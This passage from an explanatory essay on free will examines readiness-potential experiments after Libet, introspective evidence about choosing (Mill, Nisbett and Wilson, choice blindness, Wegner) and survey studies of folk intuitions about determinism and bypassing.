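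An invented example shows how this produces something like a readiness potential. Suppose a person moves whenever the activity reaches 10. The table shows four movements, with the recordings lined up at the moment of movement, as Libet's were.

| | 4 steps before | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement A | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Movement B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
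| Movement C | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Movement D | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The activity falls at some point before every movement, but the average rises in a smooth, steepening curve. The curve appears because the researcher chose only recordings that ended in a movement. Activity takes time to build up, so it was usually fairly high just before it reached 10. On other occasions it may have climbed to 8 and sunk back, but no movement followed, so those occasions never entered the average. The rising average therefore doesn't show that the brain had begun to prepare three steps before the movement. At that point in the first recording, the activity was about to drop from 6 to 2.

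Libet and colleagues considered an explanation like this in 1983, but argued that something must have begun to bias the fluctuations when the readiness potential started, so the brain would still have initiated the movement before the person was aware of it. This argument fails because, as the example shows, the average can begin to rise without any change in how the activity fluctuates.

Schurger and colleagues also tested the model by interrupting people at unpredictable moments during the task with a signal to respond quickly. If the model is right, people should respond faster when the activity happens to be high at the signal. The fastest responses did follow a slow negative shift that had begun well before the signal, although nobody could have been preparing for it. This supports the model but does not prove it, because other models can also produce a rising average and realistic waiting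 times.

Sorting recordings by their outcome can have the same problem as averaging them. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, simulated random decisions between two equal options, using signals they had designed to contain no information that could predict the choice. When they lined up the signals at the moment of decision, a standard program could still sort them by outcome with better than chance accuracy, using data from long before that moment. So a program that sorts past recordings successfully might be unable to predict a choice as it happens.

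If Schurger's model is right, no decision has been made half a second before the movement. The commitment to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, which *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, a review of this research, puts at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to Libet's corrected time for the conscious wish. This removes the main evidence that the decision comes before awareness. It does not show that the conscious wish causes the movement, since the wish might be an effect of crossing the threshold.

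### Interrupting people before they move

Libet's inference also depends on people's reports, which are less precise than they look. The students in his experiment reported moving 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active. They also placed the wish to move about 50 milliseconds earlier on days when they had first practised timing the movement itself. Errors of this size are too small to explain the 350 milliseconds between the start of the brain activity and the reported wish. A more serious problem is that people report the wish only after they have moved, so they may partly infer when they had it.

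In 2008, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett tried asking people about their intentions before they moved. They played a tone at random moments and told people to cancel their movement if they already intended to make it. This method usually puts the start of the intention one to two seconds before the movement. That is earlier than many readiness potentials begin, so taken at face value it would reverse Libet's order of events. But Gavenas and colleagues warn that people need time to check whether they have an intention, and that the tone may disturb the process being measured.

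Gavenas and colleagues used tones differently. They recruited 24 students and analysed brain recordings from the 20 who had a visible readiness potential. The students waited about three seconds and then pressed the spacebar whenever they felt like it. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold back and then say whether they had been preparing to press when they heard it. When the students managed to stop, the readiness potential before the tone was about the same whether they answered yes or no. The measurements were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When students could not stop in time, a clear readiness potential preceded the tone.

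Earlier studies had found a readiness potential before tones that interrupted people as they prepared to move. Gavenas and colleagues could reproduce that result if they counted a student's failure to stop a movement as a "yes" answer. The earlier findings may therefore have come from movements that people could no longer stop. On this evidence, the early part of the readiness potential does not indicate that someone has formed a conscious intention.

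A defender of Libet could accept this, because Libet thought the early part was unconscious. Gavenas and colleagues simulated the traditional view and found that it predicted a difference between "yes" and "no" answers. But they assumed that people can tell, when asked, whether the unconscious decision has happened, which Libet need not accept. Their best-matching simulation combined Schurger's model with answers that depended on whether brain activity kept rising in the 200 milliseconds after the tone. If people do answer this way, being asked helps to create the intention they report. The evidence for this is weak, because the expected difference in brain activity after the tone did not appear in the recordings, and every model fitted the results if the answers were unrelated to the readiness potential.

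A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026), 51 people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. When a tone interrupted them between words, they said whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. Their intentions appeared more than a second before the estimated time at which they would have started typing. In the 26 people with usable brain recordings, activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before tones that interrupted an intention. It had also shifted towards the side of the brain that controls the hand they would have used for the first letter of the intended word.

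Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Someone about to type "giraffe" has a definite plan, while someone about to press a spacebar for no reason has very little to be aware of. Some of the typists may also have been too close to typing to stop, a problem Gavenas and colleagues tried to remove. If the typing result holds up, people can be conscious of an intention early enough for it to influence the movement. Even if it doesn't, an intention can seem to begin from a fifth of a second to more than a second before an action, depending on how researchers ask, so Libet's order of events is too uncertain to support a conclusion about free will.

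### Motor cortex and the feeling of intending

The neurons Fried recorded were in areas that help to prepare movements. The primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, is the last stage in the cortex before a movement. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, recorded from this area in a 27-year-old man who could not move his hands because of a spinal injury. When he tried to close his hand, a computer detected the attempt through 96 electrodes in his motor cortex and stimulated his forearm muscles, which closed the hand.

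This arrangement let the researchers separate his intentions from his movements. They could close his hand when he did not intend to close it, or switch off the stimulation when he did. After each trial he used a clock like Libet's to report the time of his intention, the movement or a tone that followed. When he intended a movement that the researchers blocked, the neurons began to fire more strongly on average 14 milliseconds after the time he reported for his intention. The researchers put the uncertainty at about 120 milliseconds either way, so the firing and the intention roughly coincided. In Fried's study, neurons had changed their firing 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before the reported urge.

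His reports also depended on what happened after he formed the intention. He placed the intention about 600 milliseconds before the movement when his hand closed, but about 800 milliseconds before the expected movement when the researchers blocked it. People seem to judge when they intended something partly from what follows, as critics of Libet's clock suspected. Other people's results may differ, because this man reported movements and tones about half a second too early and had spent more than five years controlling his hand through a computer.

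If these timings are accurate, the feeling of intending arises at about the time the brain sends its command, rather than long after the movement is over. We would expect this whether the intention helps to cause the movement or the command causes both the feeling and the movement. In ordinary trials, the man's hand would have stayed open if he had not tried to close it, so his trying made a difference. An epiphenomenalist would answer that the neurons made the difference and the feeling merely accompanied their activity. Researchers cannot settle this disagreement with recordings of this kind, because they cannot remove the feeling while keeping the neural activity the same.

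### Choices that matter

In 1983 Libet was cautious about applying his results to choices that people think over. By 1999 he was willing to extend them to all voluntary acts. He pointed out that physicists had measured the electron's charge in one kind of apparatus and found that it was the same everywhere. But choices differ from one another in ways that electrons do not. A student in Libet's experiment had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so it is unsurprising if chance fluctuations in the brain determined when the student moved.

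In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared choices with and without consequences. Their 18 participants chose between pairs of charities by pressing one of two keys. In some trials, the choice could determine which charity received a real donation of $1,000. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, as expected, but was largely absent before the choices that could affect the donation.

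This result seriously weakens any generalisation from wrist flicks to important choices. If there is no readiness potential before an important choice, its early start cannot show that the brain made that choice unconsciously. The result also fits Schurger's model, since a person with a reason to prefer one charity does not need random fluctuations to break a tie. It does not show that conscious reasoning produced the donations, because some other unconscious process that leaves no readiness potential might have done so.

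The contrast may also be less sharp than this experiment suggests. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes during voluntary decisions* that other researchers have found larger readiness potentials before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. Fong and colleagues looked for other signs of a decision forming. They showed 49 adults pictures of balloons and told them to collect a colourful range for a party. Some balloons had two colours, and the person chose one. Others had a single colour, which the person had to accept. People pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and only afterwards showed which colour they had chosen, so the brain activity before the first press could not reflect a choice between hands.

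Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86. Before both kinds of choice, a signal over the back of the head built up gradually. It rose faster when people decided faster, and reached about the same level just before they pressed the key. The same signal appears when people judge what they are seeing, and many researchers think that in those judgments it measures the evidence gathered so far. A second signal, related to preparing the movement, behaved similarly. The readiness potential over the left motor area showed no reliable sign of evidence accumulation, and may reflect only the last stage of preparing the hand to move.

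On this account, brain activity before a free choice is the process of choosing, and a person who prefers blue balloons may choose blue because that preference influences the process. It would then be hard to say that the brain decides before the person does. But the forced choices produced much the same signals, so some of the build-up may come from recognising the colours rather than comparing preferences. Fong and colleagues also did not ask people when they became aware of their choice. Their results suggest how a preference could lead to an action through a gradual physical process, but not whether the person must be conscious of the preference for it to have that effect.

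## What people can observe of their own choices

Libet asked his students when they became aware of wanting to move, but not whether they felt they could have kept still. Many people would cite that feeling as their best evidence of free will. For example, a woman deciding whether to leave a party seems to observe directly that the choice is up to her.

Someone leaving a gathering might say that she is going home, that she is going because she is tired, and that nothing determined her to go. These claims need different evidence. She could know that she is going home but be wrong about why, if she is actually leaving because a former boss arrived. And she could be right about both what she is doing and why, even if earlier causes determined that she would leave.

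### Reid, Hamilton and Mill

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1788 that everyone has a natural conviction of acting freely. He thought people are conscious of exerting a power but not of the power itself. Still, he argued, nobody could deliberate, make a promise or feel guilty without assuming that the action was in their power, and anyone who called such a universal conviction false ought to prove it. Sir William Hamilton, who edited Reid's works, found a choice without a cause and an endless chain of causes equally inconceivable. He held that one of the two had to be real, and he thought people's consciousness of duty and responsibility showed that it was free, uncaused choice.

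John Stuart Mill replied in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865) that people are conscious of what they do and feel, but not of what they are able to do. "Consciousness is not prophetic," he wrote. People learn that they can do a thing only by having done it, or something like it.

When Mill examined his own feeling of freedom, he found only the conviction that he could have chosen the other course if he had preferred it. In his view, a man who decides against murder could have committed it only if his desire to do so had been stronger than his horror of it. Mill thought that when people imagine having acted otherwise, they always imagine having known or wanted something different.

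An anonymous reviewer attacked Mill's account in The Spectator's *Mr. J. S. Mill on Free-Will and Necessity* (1865). The reviewer argued that if "preferred" means having the stronger desire, people often choose against their preference, as a strong swimmer swims against the tide. If it means only "chosen", Mill had said only that he could have chosen the other course if he had chosen it. The reviewer agreed that weak men excuse themselves by imagining that they had known more or wanted something else, but held that a courageous man admits he might have willed otherwise with the same knowledge and desires.

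The Spectator's reviewer was right that people sometimes resist the impulse that feels strongest. Mill had tried to measure a motive's strength by the pleasure or pain it promised, and the reviewer answered that some of the most powerful motives in history were gloomy fanaticisms. But a person who resists a strong impulse does not observe that they could have given in under the same circumstances. The reviewer suggested that a man may remember acting otherwise when there was less pressure on his will, but less pressure is itself a difference in circumstances. Nobody faces the same choice twice in exactly the same state, so nobody has observed whether they would choose the same way again or differently.

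In *Psychology*, the Jesuit writer Michael Maher gave a fuller version of the libertarian argument. He described a student who receives an invitation while reading for an examination. The student's first impulse is to accept, but he holds back, thinks it over and then decides. Maher believed that careful introspection shows that the student directs his own attention and so strengthens a motive that would otherwise have been outweighed.

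Spinoza had objected that people think they are free because they are aware of their actions and ignorant of the causes. Maher answered that his confidence in his freedom came from knowing that he himself was the cause. He added that deliberating was nothing like having unwelcome ideas enter his mind against his will. Most people would recognise this difference, but it is a difference between two ways thoughts can come about. An effort of attention may still have causes that the person making it does not notice.

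### Whether choosing feels undetermined

Philosophers disagree about what they experience when they make choices. John Searle reported sensing that he could be doing something else "all other conditions remaining the same". Adolf Grünbaum sensed only that he could have acted otherwise if a different motive had prevailed. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, suspected that philosophers' theories were influencing these reports, and looked for evidence from other people.

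In a forgotten study from 1927, the psychologist Honoria Wells and five others learned the tastes of eight liquids with nonsense names. Over hundreds of trials, they chose one of two to drink and immediately reported everything they had noticed. The reports were mostly passive, such as "Ziv seemed to be attracting me rather than my determining it." After some said they were missing something in the choice, they were instructed to watch for it closely. They then began to report experiences of "self-activity", in terms they knew from psychological theories. They may have learned to notice something that was there all along, or learned to describe their choices as the theories did.

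Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 students who had not yet studied free will what they would mean by the thought "I could have chosen otherwise" after a tough decision. Sixty-two percent said they would mean that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires. Thirty-five percent would mean that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3 percent would mean neither. The researchers also had 12 people think aloud while choosing between three apartments, and these people mostly just listed what they liked and disliked.

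Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, thought the survey was a poor test because it asked about past decisions, after the experience of choosing had gone, and about hard decisions. For example, Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his writings. He might have picked "only if something had been different" to express his commitment, while still feeling that the decision was up to him.

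In their own studies, people recruited online first rated whether it felt as if they could choose either of two options. Those who agreed then had a short lesson on "causal completeness", the researchers' name for determinism. In one example, if the whole past up to Barack Obama's choice of a running mate were replayed, including everything in his mind, he would pick Joe Biden again. People who twice failed a question about the lesson did not continue. The rest rated, from 1 to 7, whether causal completeness would make their experience mistaken or mean they couldn't really have chosen differently.

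| What people considered | Number who answered | Average agreement that determinism conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled left or right (imagined) | 27 | 4.93 |
| Having been able to steer the other way years ago (imagined) | 45 | 5.24 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities (imagined) | 35 | 5.60 |
| The same choice with real money | 37 | 5.78 |
| Giving real money to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
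| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which paid 5 cents | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button paid | 38 | 2.66 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average people thought determinism conflicted with the feeling of being able to choose either option, but not with ignorance of which button paid. Whether the choice of charity was real or morally important made no reliable difference.

The wording may explain part of this. In the charity and button studies, people had just learned that under causal completeness a decision "had to happen". When they agreed that they couldn't really have chosen differently, they may only have been repeating what they had been taught. Deery and colleagues point out that the sledding study used different wording and had a similar result, although agreement was weaker.

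In *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, Honma and Inarimori (2025) add that a lesson on determinism may change how people remember an experience they had before it. They also think the button study tested the wrong kind of ignorance. Some compatibilists hold that options feel open because people do not yet know which one they will choose, but the study dealt with whether people knew which button paid.

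Even perfect surveys would show only how people interpret their experience of choosing, and the interpretation may add something that the experience lacks. The philosopher Terry Horgan distinguishes not experiencing an action as determined from experiencing it as not determined. Someone looking at a table does not see its atoms, but it would be odd to say they see that it has none. Similarly, a person who notices no cause of their choice may conclude that they felt the absence of one.

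People's interpretations also seem to shift with the question. In 2015, Deery and other colleagues asked people to rate general statements about choices, without giving them a lesson on determinism. On average, people agreed somewhat (5.06 out of 7) that they could have chosen otherwise only if their thoughts or desires had been different. Their average was just above the midpoint (4.27) on whether they could have chosen otherwise with the same thoughts and desires. In *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves call this a weak preference and doubt that the statements separated the two ideas cleanly. A person who agrees that different desires would have led to a different choice may also believe that those desires were a real possibility at the time.

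The 2013 results are still some evidence for the libertarian description of how choosing seems to people, but not for the claim that choices are undetermined, a conclusion Deery, Bedke and Nichols say they are not inclined to draw.

### Stockings, detergent and the causes of preferences

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often know what they think and feel, but have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgments. In their view, people who explain a choice usually rely on a theory of what would make someone choose that way, much as an onlooker would. So even if the woman at the party gives up the claim that nothing determined her to leave, they give reason to doubt that she knows why she left.

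In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent. Asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. In another study, people memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Memorising this pair made them about twice as likely to say "Tide". They tended to explain their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

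The stockings study is weaker evidence about individual shoppers than it seems. If position had made no difference, about 25 in every 100 shoppers would have picked the pair on the far right, but 40 did. So position may have changed the choices of only a minority of those 40, and many shoppers who denied its influence could have been right. In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made the related criticism that an experimenter who compares groups can see an effect that no participant could have noticed, because each experienced only one arrangement.

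This criticism does not show that the shoppers' own explanations were correct. Someone who said that the last pair was more finely knitted was wrong about the stockings, but may still have chosen that pair because they believed it was. Their belief could be a genuine reason for the choice, and the position of the stockings could be part of what caused the belief. Nisbett and Wilson showed that people can be unaware of influences on their preferences, but it would take more evidence to show that the reasons people give have no influence.

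### The I Spy experiment

In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley asked if people could be wrong about whether they had done something intentionally. Wegner theorized that people feel they have willed an event when they think of it just beforehand, the thought matches the event, and they see no other likely cause. Such a feeling could be mistaken even when it is vivid.

Fifty-one students took part, each with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The student and the partner rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor around a picture from an *I Spy* book showing about 50 small objects. About every 30 seconds, they had to stop the cursor. The student then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they had intended the stop.

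On most trials the partner let the student decide where to stop. On a few, the partner followed secret instructions to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" through headphones at a set time. Students gave an average rating of roughly 60 when the word came one or five seconds before the stop, and about 45 when it came 30 seconds before or one second after. Hearing an object's name did not make students stop nearer to it when they were free to choose, so the word seems to have changed the feeling rather than the movement.

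Henk Aarts and colleagues found a similar effect in 2005 in a task where people stopped a square moving around a screen. People felt more strongly that they had caused the square to stop where it did if that position had flashed just beforehand, too briefly for them to notice.

Wegner took such results to support the conclusion that human agency is an illusion. "It seems we are agents. It seems we cause what we do", he wrote in a book that Nahmias quotes in *Is Free Will an Illusion?*. The experiment supports a much weaker conclusion. The difference was about 15 points on a scale whose middle means something like "partly", and the students had their fingers on the board, sharing control with someone who misled them. Few everyday actions are so unclear. Errors in unusual cases don't show that people are always wrong about what they cause, just as misjudging the length of lines in certain drawings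 doesn't show that people always misjudge length.

A feeling of agency could also depend on inference and still usually be correct. Someone who thinks of turning on a lamp, presses the switch and sees the light come on has good grounds for thinking they turned it on. To show that conscious intentions never cause actions, Wegner would have needed evidence about what produced ordinary actions as well as about what produced the feeling. Nahmias (2002) adds that Wegner's theory conflicts with his hope that the experience of will could keep its important place in moral life, because the theory, if true, would threaten people's view of themselves as responsible.

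### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick to test people's explanations of their choices. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of 15 trials, however, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

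The 120 participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 percent of these trials. Even counting people who later said they had suspected something, the figure was about a quarter. Many of the others explained a choice they had never made. One man praised a woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers found no clear difference in detail, emotion or certainty between explanations of switched and genuine choices. Most participants who had missed the switches said they would have noticed such a trick.

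The group later tried the method on other choices:

- In a supermarket, 180 shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then sampled their favourite again from a jar whose contents the researchers had secretly swapped. They noticed on no more than a third of the switched trials.
- Of 160 people who rated moral statements, 69 percent accepted at least one of two statements that the researchers had secretly reversed, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.
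- Before the 2010 Swedish election, 162 voters filled in a political questionnaire, and the researchers altered some answers to favour the other side. The voters noticed about 22 percent of the alterations.

These studies suggest that the effect is not limited to judging strangers' faces, though they came largely from the same researchers. A separate group led by Claire Petitmengin repeated the face experiment in 2013. Participants noticed about a third of the switches under ordinary conditions, but 80 percent when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. People may therefore be able to observe more of how they choose than they normally do.

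Participants who accept the wrong photograph do so partly because they trust the experimenter and have forgotten a face they saw for a few seconds. That explains why they believe they chose it, but not where their reasons for the choice come from. The man with the preference for earrings made up a reason on the spot and apparently found it as convincing as a true one, and anyone listening would have too.

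The experiment does not show that the original choices lacked reasons. The man may have picked the other woman because she was smiling. It also does not show that people are equally bad at explaining decisions they have worked through. Someone who spends a week comparing two job offers, writing down the salaries and talking to a friend, has much better evidence of their reasons than someone who glances at two photographs. But the altered questionnaires suggest that people can find even a political opinion easier to defend than to remember, and someone who compares job offers carefully for a week may still miss an influence on their choice, such as a wish to impress the friend.

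### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people usually know what they are doing without watching themselves, which she called practical knowledge. For example, a man can write his name with his eyes shut and know what he is writing. If people learned what they were doing by watching themselves, errors like those above would threaten every claim they make about their actions.

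Anscombe's best-known example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he puts in his basket. Suppose the list has butter on it and the man picks up margarine. If the detective writes "butter", the record is wrong and needs correcting. But the man cannot put things right by changing his list to "margarine", because his mistake is in what he did. She thought that someone's knowledge of their own intentional action resembles the list, because it guides the action instead of recording it.

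She also thought that intentional actions are those to which a certain kind of "why?" applies. A man moving a pump handle can answer that he is filling the house's water tank. His answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, not a cause he found by searching his mind. This helps interpret the stockings experiment. A shopper knew without observation that she was picking out the pair she thought best, and Nisbett and Wilson gave no reason to doubt it. But she did not know why that pair seemed best to her, and she had no special authority on that question.

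Practical knowledge can fail too. William James described patients who had lost all feeling in an arm. If a patient tried to raise the arm with eyes shut while someone held it still, the patient would believe it had moved and would be astonished to see that it had not. Davidson gave the example of a man who presses hard on a form to make ten carbon copies. He does not know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. Perhaps people know without observation only what they are trying to do, and need their senses to find out whether they have done it.

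Even with this restriction, the account explains why someone going home can say so without studying her own behaviour. But although the man on Davidson's ladder can state both his reasons for climbing, this does not settle which one moved him. He can also know what he is doing without knowing whether anything determined him to do it. Anscombe did not believe that determinism was true, but her account of practical knowledge does not depend on denying it.

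### Kant and the need to think of oneself as free

Immanuel Kant defended freedom without claiming that anyone could observe it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that a rational being has to act "under the idea of freedom". Someone deciding what to do cannot treat her conclusion as the product of outside forces, because then she would no longer be judging for herself. Kant inferred that, for practical purposes, she is bound by the same laws as a being proved to be free.

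The philosopher Christine Korsgaard illustrates the claim with a person who learns that a device in her brain will control everything she does today. She might try sitting back to see what the device makes her do, but sitting back is itself a decision. To do anything, she has to set the information aside and make up her mind. MacKay and Ismael reached similar conclusions about people who receive forecasts of their own decisions.

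Kant did not think this proved that human actions escape natural causes. Three years later he wrote that anyone who completely knew a person's mind and circumstances could calculate that person's conduct as certainly as an eclipse. He still held that the person was free, because he thought natural causes govern only how things appear, not how they are in themselves. Maher accepted Kant's inference from "ought" to "can" but complained that Kant had put freedom outside the world of experience and left everything within it strictly determined.

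A person can need to assume something false. Hikers lost in fog, for example, may have to assume there is a safe way down in order to keep looking for one, even if there is none. So even if everyone who deliberates must think of themselves as free, a sceptic can reply that they are all mistaken.

It is also unclear how much people must assume when they deliberate. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thinks that anyone deliberating between two actions shows by their behaviour that they believe both are possible. In his example, someone in a room with two doors believes that one is locked but has no idea which, and so cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Tomis Kapitan holds that a deliberator needs to assume less, namely that she does not yet know which action she will choose and that she will carry out whichever she chooses. The person in the room does not make the second assumption,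 because they believe the door they choose may be locked. The woman at the party does, because she believes that she will leave if she decides to leave and stay if she decides to stay. Both of her beliefs can be true even if determinism is true.

Deery and colleagues think their results show that people assume more than Kapitan requires. But they don't settle whether people could learn to deliberate without the extra assumption, or whether options would still feel open in the stronger sense to someone convinced that determinism is true and harmless.

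## Surveys on whether mechanism or determinism threatens free will

Studies of the experience of choosing ask people about their own decisions, but most other surveys on free will ask them to judge someone else, usually a character in a story where determinism is true. Philosophers on both sides had long claimed that common sense agreed with them, and in the mid-2000s a few began to test that claim.

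The first results favoured compatibilism. Cova, in *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, describes a story in which a supercomputer knows every law of nature and the complete state of the world in 2150. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on January 26, 2195, and he does. Of the people who read the story, 76 percent said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83 percent of those asked about blame said he was blameworthy. Later stories about determinism produced the opposite answers, and researchers have since argued about which answers show what people really think.

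### Neurons and thoughts on the planet Erta

In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, Nahmias (2006) suspected that people fear mechanism more than determinism. He wrote two stories about a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like humans. In one, neuroscientists have found that the complete cause of every Ertan decision is "the particular chemical reactions and neurological processes occurring in their brain". In the other, psychologists have found that the complete cause is "the particular thoughts, desires, and plans they have at the time". Both stories trace these causes back to earlier events involving the Ertans' genes and surroundings. Each student read one story and answered two questions.

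| Students who agreed that | Neural story | Psychological story |
|---|---|---|
| Ertans can act of their own free will | 18% (4 of 22) | 72% (18 of 25) |
| Ertans deserve credit or blame | 19% (4 of 21) | 77% (17 of 22) |

Determinism is true in both stories, so it cannot explain the difference. Nahmias thought that the neural story suggests bypassing, the idea that a person's beliefs, desires and decisions play no part in causing what the person does. The story does not mention bypassing, but the students seem to have inferred it, much as Malcolm inferred that neural causes would leave no role for the intention of the man on the ladder.

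Nahmias later proposed a "causal competition principle": people judge an action unfree when they think that causes other than the agent's reasons fully produced it. The principle describes people's judgments, which may be mistaken. If Davidson was right that a desire can be a neural event, an Ertan's brain and desires are not rival causes.

The samples were small, and the table includes only students who passed a comprehension check. About a third of those who read the neural story failed the check, and 75 percent of these said that Ertans have free will. Some explained that Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry cannot explain everything we do. Counting them would raise the 18 percent to about 37, still far below the figure for the psychological story. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran also compared neural and psychological causes in a 2007 study. FORRT's *Free Will, Moral Responsibility,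 and Mechanism*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records that another team repeated that study successfully in 2018.

Nahmias acknowledged that a libertarian can explain the difference another way. Students who read the psychological story may have assumed that the Ertans freely chose their thoughts and plans, and so ignored the determinism. The experiment also used only deterministic stories, so it could not show whether people find mechanism alarming by itself. Testing that would require a neural story that includes chance. Nahmias predicted that people would deny free will just as often after reading such a story.

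### French fries in Universe A

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) described determinism without mentioning brains. In their Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries, "it had to happen". Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. About 90 percent of participants thought Universe B was more like ours.

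When Nichols and Knobe asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, about 85 percent said no. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. 72 percent of this group said he was fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe concluded that people are incompatibilists but that anger distorts their judgment. As further evidence, they found that only 23 percent thought a tax cheat in Universe A could be fully responsible, compared with 64 percent for a rapist.

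Emotion now looks like a poor explanation for compatibilist answers. Cova reports that he and Adam Feltz combined all known attempts to repeat the comparison between mild and shocking crimes and found only a very small difference. Patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional responses gave mostly compatibilist answers about particular wrongdoers, as healthy people do.

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, proposed a different explanation, bypassing, in which readers mistakenly think that people's wants have no effect on what they do. Readers may think this about Universe A because its general description does not say how wants affect actions. They would find it harder to think this about Bill, who kills his family because of what he wants. The wording may also encourage the mistake. Nahmias had complained that saying a decision in Universe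 B "does not have to happen" makes it sound as if a decision in Universe A has to happen regardless of what came before. Determinism implies only that it has to happen given the past and the laws of nature.

### Which judgment comes first

To test their explanation, Murray and Nahmias compared people who read about Universe A with people who read about a universe that starts again and again from the same conditions and always has the same history. Everyone rated statements about free will, responsibility and blame. They also rated four statements about bypassing, such as "what a person wants has no effect on what they end up doing". The researchers then used mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor affects another by way of something in between:

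1. Check that the description people read predicts their answers about free will and responsibility.
2. Check that the description also predicts their answers about bypassing.
3. Check that their answers about bypassing predict their answers about free will and responsibility.
4. Compare people who gave similar answers about bypassing. If the description no longer predicts what they think about free will, bypassing can account for its effect.

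The results passed all four checks, but the analysis assumes a causal direction that it cannot establish. Suppose patients who take one pill sleep longer and are more cheerful than patients who take another, and patients who sleep equally long are equally cheerful whichever pill they took. The pill may improve their mood by helping them sleep, or help them sleep by improving their mood. Rose and Nichols report in *The Lesson of Bypassing* that when Murray and Nahmias reversed the order of their own analysis, the results passed the checks again.

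Rose and Nichols ran a new study with 60 people, who all read about both universes and then answered questions about only one. They used a computer program to search for the causal order that best fitted the answers. In the best-fitting order, determinism led people to deny free will, and denying it led them to agree with the statements about bypassing. Murray and Nahmias's order did not fit. On this account, people's incompatibilism causes the apparent confusion about bypassing.

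It is not obvious why denying free will would make anyone think that wants have no effect. Rose and Nichols suggest that people think of decisions as undetermined by nature, so that nobody in Universe A really makes any. In a second study, 47 percent of those who read about John's French fries said that people in his universe do not make decisions, while only 12 percent of those who read about John doing a sum said that people there do not add numbers. This explains why people would agree that decisions have no effect in Universe A. It explains less well why they would say the same of wants and beliefs, since a person who makes no decisions could still eat because of hunger.

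Cova shows that the program's result is also weak evidence. He simulated 200 participants whose beliefs about bypassing determined their answers about free will. When he added enough random error to the bypassing scores, the program gave the wrong causal order. Real bypassing scores probably contain a lot of error, because the statements are ambiguous. If a hypnotist gives a loving husband an irresistible urge to be cruel to his wife, what he wants affects what he does in the sense that he acts on the urge, but what he really wants has no effect. Rose and Nichols's method could therefore have led them to the wrong order, though the simulation does not show that it did.

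Murray and Nahmias ran a more direct test, in which they explicitly told some people that determinism did not involve bypassing to see whether their other answers changed. These people attributed more free will and responsibility, which is some evidence that believing in bypassing leads people to deny freedom. However, the share who thought bypassing happened in Universe A fell only from 66 to 49 percent, so about half did not accept what they had been told.

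Knobe found that people tend to reject the idea that, in a deterministic universe, programs and data have no effect on what computers do. So people can understand that something fully determined by earlier causes still has effects, but they find this harder to accept about human choices.

### A scanner that predicts every vote

In 2014 Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter gave people a scenario in which neuroscientists can use brain activity to "predict with 100% accuracy every single decision a person will make". The neuroscientists correctly predict that a woman named Jill will vote for Green for governor, using brain activity that occurs before she is aware of her decision. People overwhelmingly said that Jill had free will. This fits the causal competition principle, since the neuroscientists can predict Jill's vote without displacing her reasons for it. It also suggests that mentioning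 the brain is not enough to alarm people.

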